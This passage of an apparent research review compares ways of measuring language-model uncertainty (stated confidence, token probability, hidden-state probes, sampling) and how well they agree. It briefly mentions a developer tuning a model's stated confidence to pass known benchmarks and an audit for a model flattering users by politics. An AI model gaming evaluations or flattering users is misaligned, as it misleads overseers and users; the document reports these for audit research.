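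The researchers also measured different things. In the multiple-choice study, steering changed whether the model abstained, and it was applied at the position that directly produced that choice. The equivalent position in the open-question study is the final colon, which directly produces the rating, and steering worked there too. For stated confidence, the multiple-choice study shows only that activations before the answer predict it, which doesn't establish that the model uses them when it writes the rating. Steering before a multiple-choice answer and then asking for a rating would test that.

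### Errors that token probability misses

If stated confidence involves a separate evaluation, it should help predict when a model notices its own mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested this by showing Gemma 3 27B its answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and asking whether each was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors.

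Token probability and stated confidence predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but stated confidence did (0.737). Part of this advantage may arise because the model reads and judges its answer both when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to reject the answer. A general tendency to accept certain kinds of answer would therefore affect both judgements.

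Activations at the line break after the answer predicted the rejections better than either measure. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The same activations predicted which of these changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while Gemma's observable signals, including stated confidence, did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC for activations was 0.774. A signal that can distinguish errors the model can fix from other errors contains more than doubt about the answer, although the effect in Gemma is small.

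### Four measures in one conversation

In all these experiments, the user never replies to the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures as a conversation continued. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, and the user then asked again, agreed, or objected and gave another answer. Tran trained a correctness probe on the model's first answers and did not retrain it. The table shows the average change in each measure after the user's message.

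| User's message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Hidden-state probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell in every case, even when the user agreed. The answer's average token probability rose, probably because a model can easily repeat an answer already in the conversation. P(True) did not change much unless the user proposed a wrong answer. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seemed to follow the answer the model settled on, whether or not that answer was true.

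Token probability and stated confidence also swapped rank as predictors of correctness. Before the user proposed a wrong answer, token probability had an AUROC of 0.852 and stated confidence had 0.564. Afterwards, token probability fell to 0.630 and stated confidence rose to 0.729, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. Comparing measures on single questions may therefore be of little help in choosing one for a chat.

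The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence did not fall consistently in other model families, and the probe's tendency to rise on repeated errors replicated on new questions only in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tran preregistered two hypotheses about how the probe and stated confidence would respond to persuasion. One failed and the other was inconclusive, so the comparison of the four measures is exploratory.

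The results show that one measure can't replace another after a user replies, but they don't establish Tran's conclusion that measures which respond to different parts of a message can't all estimate one underlying confidence. Each measure could reflect the same confidence plus a bias of its own. For example, repetition could raise token probability, and longer conversations could lower stated confidence. The averages in the table would then diverge even if the underlying confidence did not change.

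### One quantity or several

The main alternative is that a model has a single internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and that each measure is a noisy reading of it. Much of the evidence fits this explanation equally well. Noise lowers correlations, so a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't show that the underlying signals differ. The finding that each measure independently predicts abstention doesn't show this either, because two noisy readings of one quantity predict better together than either does alone. Even the second-order model is compatible with a single estimate because, as Fleming and Daw note, it covers cases where confidence is just a noisy copy of the evidence behind the decision.

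The single-quantity reading makes one testable prediction. If the noise in each measure is independent of everything else, the less noisy measure should predict every outcome better. But in both Phase 2 and Phase 4 of the abstention study, Gemma 3 27B's token probability predicted correctness better, while its stated confidence predicted abstention better. In GPT-4o, token probability predicted correctness much better than stated confidence did, but abstention only slightly better. The results on error detection show the same pattern. These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the single-quantity reading, though the only clear reversal is in Gemma.

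A defender of the rival account can reply that the noise is not independent. Perhaps some topics make a model cautious however good its answers are, which would affect both its ratings and its decisions to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to settle the question with eight models, including four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a later prompt whether to give that answer to a user or abstain.

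Stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probability predicted the two about equally well. Kumaran recognizes that a single noisy estimate could produce the same gap if the model abstains whenever the estimate is low. To test this, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. He argues that if the remainder were only noise, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness. In the four non-reasoning models, it predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to stand by the answer.

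The conclusion doesn't follow from this test. If a model abstains when its noisy estimate is low, the noise affects the decision and so predicts abstention. For example, suppose the true signal and the noise have equal variance and the model abstains on half the questions. The noise alone would then predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness only at chance (0.5), which is the pattern Kumaran attributes to a separate component. His results do rule out random error in writing the rating, because that error could not have carried over to a decision made in response to a different prompt. Something stable in the model influences both the rating and the decision and doesn't track correctness, but it could be either a readiness to commit or a persistent error in a single estimate.

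Steering gives a more direct test. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found one direction for stated confidence and another for token probability, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering towards low confidence along the rest of the stated-confidence direction made the model abstain more often, and steering along the rest of the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. This suggests that the two have separable influences on abstention. He did not attempt the separation in Gemma 3 27B because the two original directions were so similar, with a cosine of about 0.80. Most of the other evidence for two kinds of confidence comes from Gemma 3 27B.

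To distinguish the two readings, researchers would have to steer the model before it answers. Once it has answered, the answer's token probabilities are fixed, so steering can change its stated confidence without changing them, even if both came from one estimate. The researchers would look for one direction that changes the probabilities of the answer options but not the stated confidence, and another that changes the stated confidence and the decision to abstain but not the probabilities. Finding both in several models would be strong evidence for separate signals. If every direction that changed one measure also changed the other in a fixed proportion, a single estimate would be the better explanation.

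## The case for using each measure to check the other

Nobody can observe a model's true confidence directly to check which measure is accurate. Repeated sampling comes closest, because enough replies reveal how widely a model's answers vary, but that variation is not the chance that an answer is correct. An answer key can show whether a measure predicts errors on test questions, but not why, and users mostly ask questions for which they have no key.

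Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and often deal with it by measuring a trait in more than one way. If two methods with different faults give the same result, that result is less likely to come from a fault in either one. Black-box and white-box measures look well suited to this kind of check. The wording of a prompt can distort the confidence a model states, and the choice of training questions can distort a hidden-state probe, but there is no obvious reason for the two distortions to affect the same answers in the same way.

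### Agreement is only half of the test

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They called agreement between different methods convergent validity. They also required discriminant validity, meaning that a measure should not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. An anxiety questionnaire fails this test if its scores mostly track people's vocabulary, even if it agrees well with another questionnaire. Reliability is a weaker property because it only requires agreement between two very similar methods. Asking a model for its confidence twice in the same words tests reliability, while comparing its stated confidence with a hidden-state probe tests convergent validity.

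To test both kinds of validity, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. For language models, a good second trait is familiarity, or how well known a question's subject is. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so a faulty confidence measure could easily pick up familiarity instead. A researcher can measure familiarity from outside by asking the model to rate how well known the subject is, and from inside by training a probe to predict the subject's Wikipedia page views, which the PopQA dataset uses to grade popularity. The table shows illustrative correlations for a successful result. It uses confidence instead of uncertainty so that high scores on one trait go with high scores on the other.

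| | Stated confidence | Stated familiarity | Correctness probe | Popularity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | | | |
| Stated familiarity | 0.45 | 0.90 | | |
| Correctness probe | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | |
| Popularity probe | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The diagonal gives each measure's reliability, which should be the highest value, according to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The convergent correlations, 0.60 for confidence and 0.65 for familiarity, support validity because they are well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, whether the methods differ (0.30) or match (0.45). If stated confidence correlated at 0.85 with stated familiarity, the likely explanation would be that the model rates everything high, or everything low, on certain questions.

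A convergent correlation can be high even when neither measure is valid. Suppose stated confidence and the correctness probe each correlate with familiarity at 0.8 and have nothing else in common. They would still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is higher than the 0.60 in the table. The other correlations would reveal this, because both measures would correlate more strongly with familiarity than with each other. A further check is to compare only questions about equally popular subjects, which in this example would make the correlation between the two measures disappear.

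A well-informed confidence score should be lower for obscure subjects, so some correlation with familiarity is legitimate. Answer length is another useful trait to include, because sequence probability falls as answers get longer. Researchers can measure length by counting words, so they don't need two methods for it.

It isn't always clear what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of the procedure, lists this ambiguity among the problems that have limited later statistical versions. It also arises for language models. Kumaran and colleagues hold that token probability and stated confidence reflect separate signals. If they are right, these are two traits, and a low correlation between them doesn't indicate a fault. But if a model has a single estimate of its own accuracy, they are two methods of measuring one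 trait, and a low correlation is evidence that at least one of them measures it poorly.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1. After most answers, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet that it was right. Models that kept more of their wrong answers also bet on more of them, with a correlation of 0.82. Keeping wrong answers was almost unrelated (−0.10) to withdrawing answers on questions where most models kept theirs. Cacioli counts the first result as convergent validity and the second as discriminant validity. However, a model makes both the keeping and betting choices in text, about an answer it has just given, so the 0.82 correlation could reflect a general habit of endorsing answers. Comparing these choices with token probabilities or a probe would be a stronger test.

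### What a second confident reading is worth

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a measure assigns high confidence to 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it assigns high confidence to 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so a high-confidence answer has a 63/75 = 84% chance of being right. If a second measure has the same rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both assign high confidence to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of right answers and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong ones. That is 56.7 right answers and 4.8 wrong ones, so an answer with high confidence on both measures has a 92% chance of being right.

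If the added measure merely copies the original, the figure stays at 84%. The general rule is easier to see in odds. The odds of a right answer start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and each independent confident reading multiplies them by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. For a measure that isn't independent, the multiplier is

P(B confident | right, A confident) / P(B confident | wrong, A confident),

where A is the original measure and B is the added one. For a copy this is 1/1, which adds nothing. Partial overlap falls in between. If B trusts 90% of the right answers that A trusts, but also 70% of the wrong ones, the multiplier is 1.29 and the final figure is 87%. Agreement is therefore worth only as much as the independence of the errors.

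Independent measures also sort answers into more useful groups.

| Verdict of two independent measures | Share of answers | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 61.5% | 92% |
| Only one confident | 27.0% | 47% |
| Neither confident | 11.5% | 6% |

A system could accept the answers in the top row, withhold those in the bottom row and send the rest to a person. However, requiring both measures to indicate confidence excludes 19% of right answers from the top row, compared with 10% for one measure.

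The same example shows that a higher correlation isn't always better. Across all 100 answers, the two independent measures' verdicts have a correlation of only 0.28, and only because both track correctness. A copy of one measure would have a correlation of 1 with it and be useless as a check. A high correlation is evidence that two measures track the same thing, but catching more errors requires measures that fail on different answers. A researcher can't tell from the correlation whether they do without also knowing which answers were right.

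It is hard to guarantee that two methods are independent, even when they look different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models described their own behaviour with ratings of that behaviour by people and by other language models. The self-descriptions were highly reliable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. For responsiveness to users, one of the traits, self-description correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only the language models as a check would have found good convergence. The difference between those two correlations barely reached significance in a single test (p = 0.04), and the study wasn't about uncertainty, but it shows how agreement caused by a shared fault could be mistaken for validity.

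Some uncertainty measures are derived from others. For example, a probe trained to predict the spread of sampled answers can't independently confirm what sampling shows. Measures can also share errors when a model has a misconception. Chauhan points out that when a model repeats the same wrong answer with high probability, neither sampling agreement nor token probability reveals the error. Both measure the model's certainty accurately, but they wrongly suggest that the same answers are correct.

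### What each kind of measure can catch in the other

White-box measures can reveal that training or prompting has shaped the confidence a model reports. Ghosh and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models stated confidence of 90 or more in most of their numerical replies. If token probability varied widely across those questions, the uniform confidence would more likely come from how the models report it than from the questions. Deliberate changes to a model's replies are another reason to use white-box measures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer who knows the tests can alter a model's output on them without correcting the underlying flaw. For instance, a developer could train a model to state moderate confidence on well-known benchmarks.

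An internal measure would help explain DeepSeek-R1's behavior in Cacioli's study. The model tended to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones. For 37% of the questions it got right, it withdrew the answer and also bet that it was correct. It may have misread the option to withdraw, or it may have been more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Because its weights are public, researchers could compare its decisions to withdraw and to bet with its token probabilities. If right answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones, misreading would be the better explanation.

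Black-box measures can in turn expose faults in white-box ones. Suppose a correctness probe gives every question about minor film actors a score of about 0.1. For some of these actors, however, the model names the same film in all ten samples, and for others it names ten different films. The probe has missed this difference, probably because its score depends on the questions' topic. Sampling can also correct the inflated token probability of an answer that follows a chain of reasoning, because new runs may reach a different answer.

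When two measures disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. One way to find out, without assuming that either is right, is to change something that should affect uncertainty and see which measure responds. When Ferdous darkened photographs, stated confidence failed this test by staying at about 0.9. The semantic entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues passed a similar test, since its estimate of uncertainty fell when the model received a passage containing the answer.

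### What combining measures gains

If black-box and white-box measures contain different information about errors, a score that combines them should predict errors better than either alone. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested a weighted average of several scores on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and sampled fifteen extra replies to each question. They chose the weights using some graded answers and tested the average on others. The average had a higher AUROC than any of its components in 18 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs. It had the best F1, which depends on the choice of threshold, in 16.

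This is good evidence for combining scores, but weaker evidence for combining black-box with white-box ones. The average also included verdicts from language models that judged whether each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 provided no token probabilities, so its average had no white-box component, but it still beat its components on five of the six benchmarks. For the other three models, which did have white-box scores, the average beat its components in 13 of 18 cases.

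Token probabilities can add information when a model's sampled answers barely vary. On two of the benchmarks, the multiple-choice sets CSQA and AI2-ARC, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave almost exactly the same reply every time, and discarding answers with low black-box scores did not improve its accuracy. Fifteen samples can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, since even at 0.99 all fifteen will match 86% of the time. On AI2-ARC, average token probability was the best measure, with an AUROC of 0.93.

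Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, combined just two measures, in a method called CoCoA. In one version, the uncertainty of an answer y to a question x is

U(y | x) = −log p(y | x) × (average dissimilarity between y and the sampled answers),

where p(y | x) is the sequence probability and a separate model scores dissimilarity from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer has a probability of only 0.35 because there are several ways to word it. If the other samples nearly all mean the same thing, with an average dissimilarity of 0.05, its uncertainty is 1.05 × 0.05 = 0.05. If the samples disagree, with an average of 0.6, it is 0.63.

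The method needs no graded answers to set its weights, and it outperformed each of its parts in every test of three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for Llama, averaged over the datasets for each task.

| Task | Sequence probability | Dissimilarity of samples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 |
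| Translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 |
| Summarization | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 |

Across the three models, the combined score's gain over the better of its two parts was largest in translation (0.09 to 0.11) and smallest in question answering (0.01 to 0.03). Most studies of convergence use question answering, which may be the task where combining measures helps least. Vashurin and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation, in which a small network predicts the dissimilarity from the model's activations. This version kept most of the gain, although both parts of its score came from inside the model. A combination can therefore succeed without a black-box measure, as long as its parts contain different information.

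Multiplying the two parts has a drawback for safety, because one low factor makes the product low. An answer with a probability of 0.95 gets an uncertainty of only 0.03 even if the samples disagree with it strongly. In the earlier example, if we accepted every answer that either measure trusted, 78% would be right, which is worse than using one measure. CoCoA ranks answers instead of applying that rule, and answers that both measures trust still rank as the most certain. For high-risk uses, though, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties, so that fewer answers are accepted.

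Hobelsberger and colleagues also tested CoCoA on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and found smaller benefits. CoCoA had a higher AUROC than sequence probability alone on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions (0.687 compared with 0.673) and on SQuAD's questions about passages (0.844 compared with 0.836). With 500 and 310 questions, gains this small could be due to chance. The two measures tied at 0.841 on TriviaQA, and CoCoA did worse on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, at 0.786 compared with 0.838. Vashurin and colleagues had warned that general measures of similarity can miss small errors in precise reasoning, and two solutions with different final numbers can look much alike. CoCoA also needed ten extra samples per question, while sequence probability required almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

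### Who can make the comparison

Checking black-box and white-box measures against each other requires access to the model's internals as well as its outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits of AI systems need this access for many reasons besides measuring uncertainty. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so failing to find a fault doesn't show that there is none. With access to the weights, they can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain the model to look for dormant abilities and study its activations.

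Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. They argue that if a classifier couldn't detect from the model's activations whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against that kind of flattery than any set of sample conversations. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a model has no hidden uncertainty about its answers. In both cases, a classifier might fail only because it is too simple, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

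*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit and as less risky than stronger access. Black-box access works for any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This matters for uncertainty because users act on a model's answers and stated confidence, whatever its activations contain. The paper does not settle which situations justify stronger access.

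The main objection to giving auditors more access is that a leak could cost the developer its trade secrets and let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** Auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights. They might develop the tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Physical.** Auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
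- **Legal.** Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest bind auditors, as they do in finance.

Each of these options has drawbacks. On-site work is expensive, and researchers have not yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure, because some combinations of internal values would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Measuring uncertainty requires less access than a full audit. Token probabilities are enough for several white-box measures. For a hidden-state probe, the auditor could supply graded questions and training code, and the company could return only the probe's scores. The auditor would then have to trust that the company had run the code on the model it sells.

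Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had used black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation. In 2026, public access to closed models is still mostly limited to text, since Anthropic and OpenAI withhold or restrict token probabilities. Evaluators with a private agreement may get more access. Those without one can compare a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its sampled answers, but both are black-box measures, so a fault that affects everything the model writes could go unnoticed.

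Ashuach and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same questions, so an open-weight model can partly substitute for a closed one. An evaluator with a closed model's graded answers could train a probe on an open model to predict the closed model's mistakes. The probe might catch errors that the closed model's stated confidence misses. But it would mostly measure how hard the questions are, so it couldn't show whether the closed model's stated confidence matches its internal state.

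## When the measures agree and how closely

How closely two measures of uncertainty agree depends mostly on which two are compared. Measures that use the same token probabilities, or the same sampled answers, often rank answers similarly. A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to the probability it assigns to its answer across individual questions. Some published correlations are much higher, largely because of how researchers grouped or adjusted the scores.

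### Stated confidence and token probability

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 30 open-weight models on eight classification tasks that ranged from judging grammar to answering MMLU's exam questions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and most had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence in the same reply, and the team compared that rating with the probability the model assigned to the option.

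When each measure was averaged over all the questions in a setting (one model, one task and one prompt), the two averages had a correlation of 0.48 across settings. Within a setting, the correlation from question to question averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. A system used to decide which answers to trust depends on the question-level correlation.

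Much of the 0.48 comes from combining two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, tend to have both higher stated confidence and higher token probabilities than base models, so combining the two kinds produces a positive correlation. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. On individual questions, the correlation was higher for instruction-tuned models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

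The two measures can also give very different values. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. Even with this gap, the two measures could still rank the questions in the same order.

The abstention study described earlier found higher question-level correlations, from 0.32 to 0.43, in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. These models are mostly larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, but they also rated their answers with verbal labels in a separate prompt, so size may not explain the higher correlations.

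A large model's stated confidence can also show almost no correlation with its token probabilities. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 translate English into five languages, then asked them for their confidence in each word or token. The average correlation with token probability ranged from −0.07 to 0.16, depending on the model and how it was asked. Correlations were highest when the models were asked for a number for each whole word.

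Synonyms probably explain part of this result, because two good translations of a word split the probability between them. The ratings were also coarse, since every rating was a multiple of 0.1 and nearly all of Aya 23's were multiples of 0.2. Marashian and colleagues did not tell the models that they were rating their own translations, so the ratings resemble a reviewer's judgement more than a self-report.

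### Difficulty, size and prompting

Zhang and colleagues report that agreement tends to be higher on easier tasks, but their evidence is weak. Across the eight tasks, going from chance to perfect accuracy was associated with a 0.36 rise in the correlation (95% confidence interval −0.84 to 1.56). In one task, Ruin Names, models choose the funny misspelling of an artist's or film's name. They did poorly on it, yet their two measures agreed well, perhaps because both reflected how familiar a spelling looked. Without that task, the estimated rise is 1.07 and the interval (0.08 to 2.06) excludes zero, but the researchers treat this only as a check on the main result.

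They also estimated the slope separately for 45 combinations of model and prompt. It was positive in 30 of them but averaged only 0.03, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.22. Easier tasks may well bring the measures closer together, but the data do not show by how much.

The evidence on model size is somewhat firmer. Agreement tended to rise with size in base models, but levelled off or fell in instruction-tuned ones. In a regression that also included the task, the model family and the spread of both measures, the correlation was 0.011 higher for each extra billion parameters (interval 0.004 to 0.018). The regression compares existing models, which also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause.

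Small changes to a prompt can halve the agreement. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the ordinary prompt. The correlation fell to 0.15 when they began the prompt by criticizing the model's earlier answers, to 0.13 when they began by praising those answers, and to 0.18 when they added an irrelevant remark. All three additions, even the criticism, raised stated confidence. Telling the model to report its own final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

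For base models, the prompt included two worked examples with confidence scores. Giving both examples the same score made the model's own scores vary less and reduced agreement. The researchers tried many pairs of scores on three of the tasks and kept those that best balanced agreement with accuracy, so their results for base models may be somewhat higher than an untuned prompt would give.

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with the full, white-box version of semantic entropy on questions with free-form answers, reversing the entropy so that high values meant certainty. They report results for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On TriviaQA, the correlation averaged about 0.40 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for the base models. On CoQA, where answers depend on a passage and the preceding conversation, the averages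 were 0.08 and −0.03, respectively.

The TriviaQA figures are higher than those for classification, possibly because the researchers averaged stated confidence over five replies, which removes some noise. Their prompts also attached random confidence scores to the example answers. A model that copied this pattern would state confidence unrelated to its answers, and base models may have been more prone to this because they mainly continue the patterns they are given.

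### Measures that share evidence

Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 measures for three older instruction-tuned models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) on four tasks. They correlated the seven measures that were best at detecting errors and averaged the correlations over the twelve combinations of model and task.

Three of the seven measures had correlations of at least 0.78 with one another: sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability, and a version of CoCoA, the combined score described in the previous section. Claim-conditioned probability also starts from token probabilities but accounts for whether the alternative tokens would have changed the meaning. CoCoA includes sequence probability, so some of the correlation between those two follows from how CoCoA is defined.

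Eccentricity, the only black-box measure among the seven, correlated weakly with all the others. It measures how scattered ten sampled replies are, using a separate model's judgments of which ones contradict each other. CoCoA used the same ten replies, so different samples can't explain its weak correlation with eccentricity.

The two kinds of measure partly scored different things, since eccentricity describes a question while sequence probability describes a single answer. Two of the four tasks called for answers of around 200 tokens, where differences in wording and length can easily affect the scores more than doubt about the facts does. The measures might agree more closely on short factual answers.

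Two white-box measures can also have little in common. Agnimo and colleagues computed a score from attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The score had a correlation of 0.61 with the number of tokens in the answer, and lower correlations with the probability-based measures. The researchers suggest that the score follows length because it adds up a contribution from every token.

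*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) found a similar grouping when language models marked students' work. Measures that counted how often each grade came up correlated strongly with one another, and so did measures that compared replies in the same way. This pattern varied little across models and questions.

Shared evidence can also produce agreement between black-box and white-box measures. Kossen and colleagues trained probes on the results of sampling, and the probes predicted those results well. In reasoning models, *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong correlations between a model's stated confidence and a score based on token probabilities. The score compares the probabilities of words typical of successful reasoning with those of words typical of unsuccessful reasoning, added up over a whole reasoning trace. The stated confidence refers to the same trace, so both measures reflect how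 the reasoning went.

### Saturation

Two measures can correlate only if both vary, and the stated confidence of small models often hardly varies. Cacioli (2026) found this in a pre-registered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. The study put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

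On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and the share was at least 72% in every model. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50. Cacioli had predicted that average token log probability would explain less than 20% of the variance in stated confidence, and for the median model it explained 6%. Qwen2.5 3B, whose stated confidence barely varied, scored −4.61 and pulled the mean proportion explained down to −0.60. A negative value means that the regression predicted stated confidence on new questions worse than a constant would.

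An explained variance of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, which is at least as high as Zhang and colleagues' average. Saturation could cause part of this weakness, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.60, but the model reports one of them using only two values, a high one for 92% of answers and a low one for the rest. The correlation falls to 0.33. If 99% of answers get the high value, it falls to 0.16. Under the 92% assumption, Cacioli's 0.24 would be about 0.45 without saturation. That is a moderate relationship, so saturation probably hides a good deal of agreement in these models, but not a near-perfect match.

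The stated scores still contain some information about difficulty. When Cacioli averaged each question's stated confidence over the seven models, the average had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. The study used a single bare prompt and always took the most likely token, and a richer prompt might spread the scores out. Cacioli also tried ten verbal labels, but five of the models that had answered most questions correctly with the numerical prompt got fewer than 5% right with the verbal one.

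Confidence scores from larger commercial models also cluster in a narrow range. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers rated texts and stated their confidence in each rating. About 30% of the confidences were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. Scores in a narrow range can still correlate with correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.7 points, but it had a statistically significant negative correlation with correctness.

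Token probabilities can also saturate. The chosen option had an average probability of 0.88 in Zhang and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, compared with less than 0.60 in the base models. They think this is why agreement stops rising with model size after instruction tuning. The spread of stated scores also mattered. The standard deviation of these scores on the ten-point scale fell from 1.23 for Qwen2.5 14B to 0.71 for Qwen3 14B, both base versions, and the average correlation for Qwen models fell from 0.34 to 0.22 between the two generations. In Zhang and colleagues' regressions, a wider spread went with closer rankings but also with a larger numerical gap between the measures.

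### Pooling easy and hard questions

Although saturation makes agreement look weaker than it is, pooling different sets of questions can exaggerate it. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and the hidden-state probe across all the test questions for their Qwen2.5 models. After they calibrated each measure separately for every combination of model and question set, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83.

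Calibrating in this way gives higher scores to easier question sets. If a model gets 80% of an easy set right and 20% of a hard set, both measures will average about 0.8 on the easy set and 0.2 on the hard one. Suppose each measure has a standard deviation of 0.15 within each set, and the two are uncorrelated there. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the variance between the sets is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.15² = 0.0225. The pooled correlation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.80.

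Two random scores would also agree almost perfectly on this test, because calibrating them separately on each set would bring both close to that set's success rate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.83 mostly reflects differences in difficulty. The agreement also depends on the answer key, because the success rates come from it.

The correlation of 0.48 between Zhang and colleagues' averages has a similar weakness, since it could reflect differences between base and instruction-tuned models, as it could between hard and easy questions in the earlier case. Calculating correlations within one model and one set of questions avoids this problem. Pooling raw scores can also hide agreement. If one model states higher confidence than another but assigns lower probabilities, the pooled scores can show no correlation even when the two measures are positively correlated within each model.

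### How noise limits a correlation

Two measures of exactly the same thing will not correlate perfectly if either is noisy. Suppose each score is a true value plus random error. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true value. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

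Because the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root of the product of two measures' reliabilities is a ceiling on their observed correlation. This result goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies it to tests of language models, gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly reliable criterion can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses both reliabilities to compare people's ratings of images with a model's, assuming that both sets of ratings are noisy measurements of one underlying score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that an observed correlation can still exceed the ceiling by chance in a small sample.

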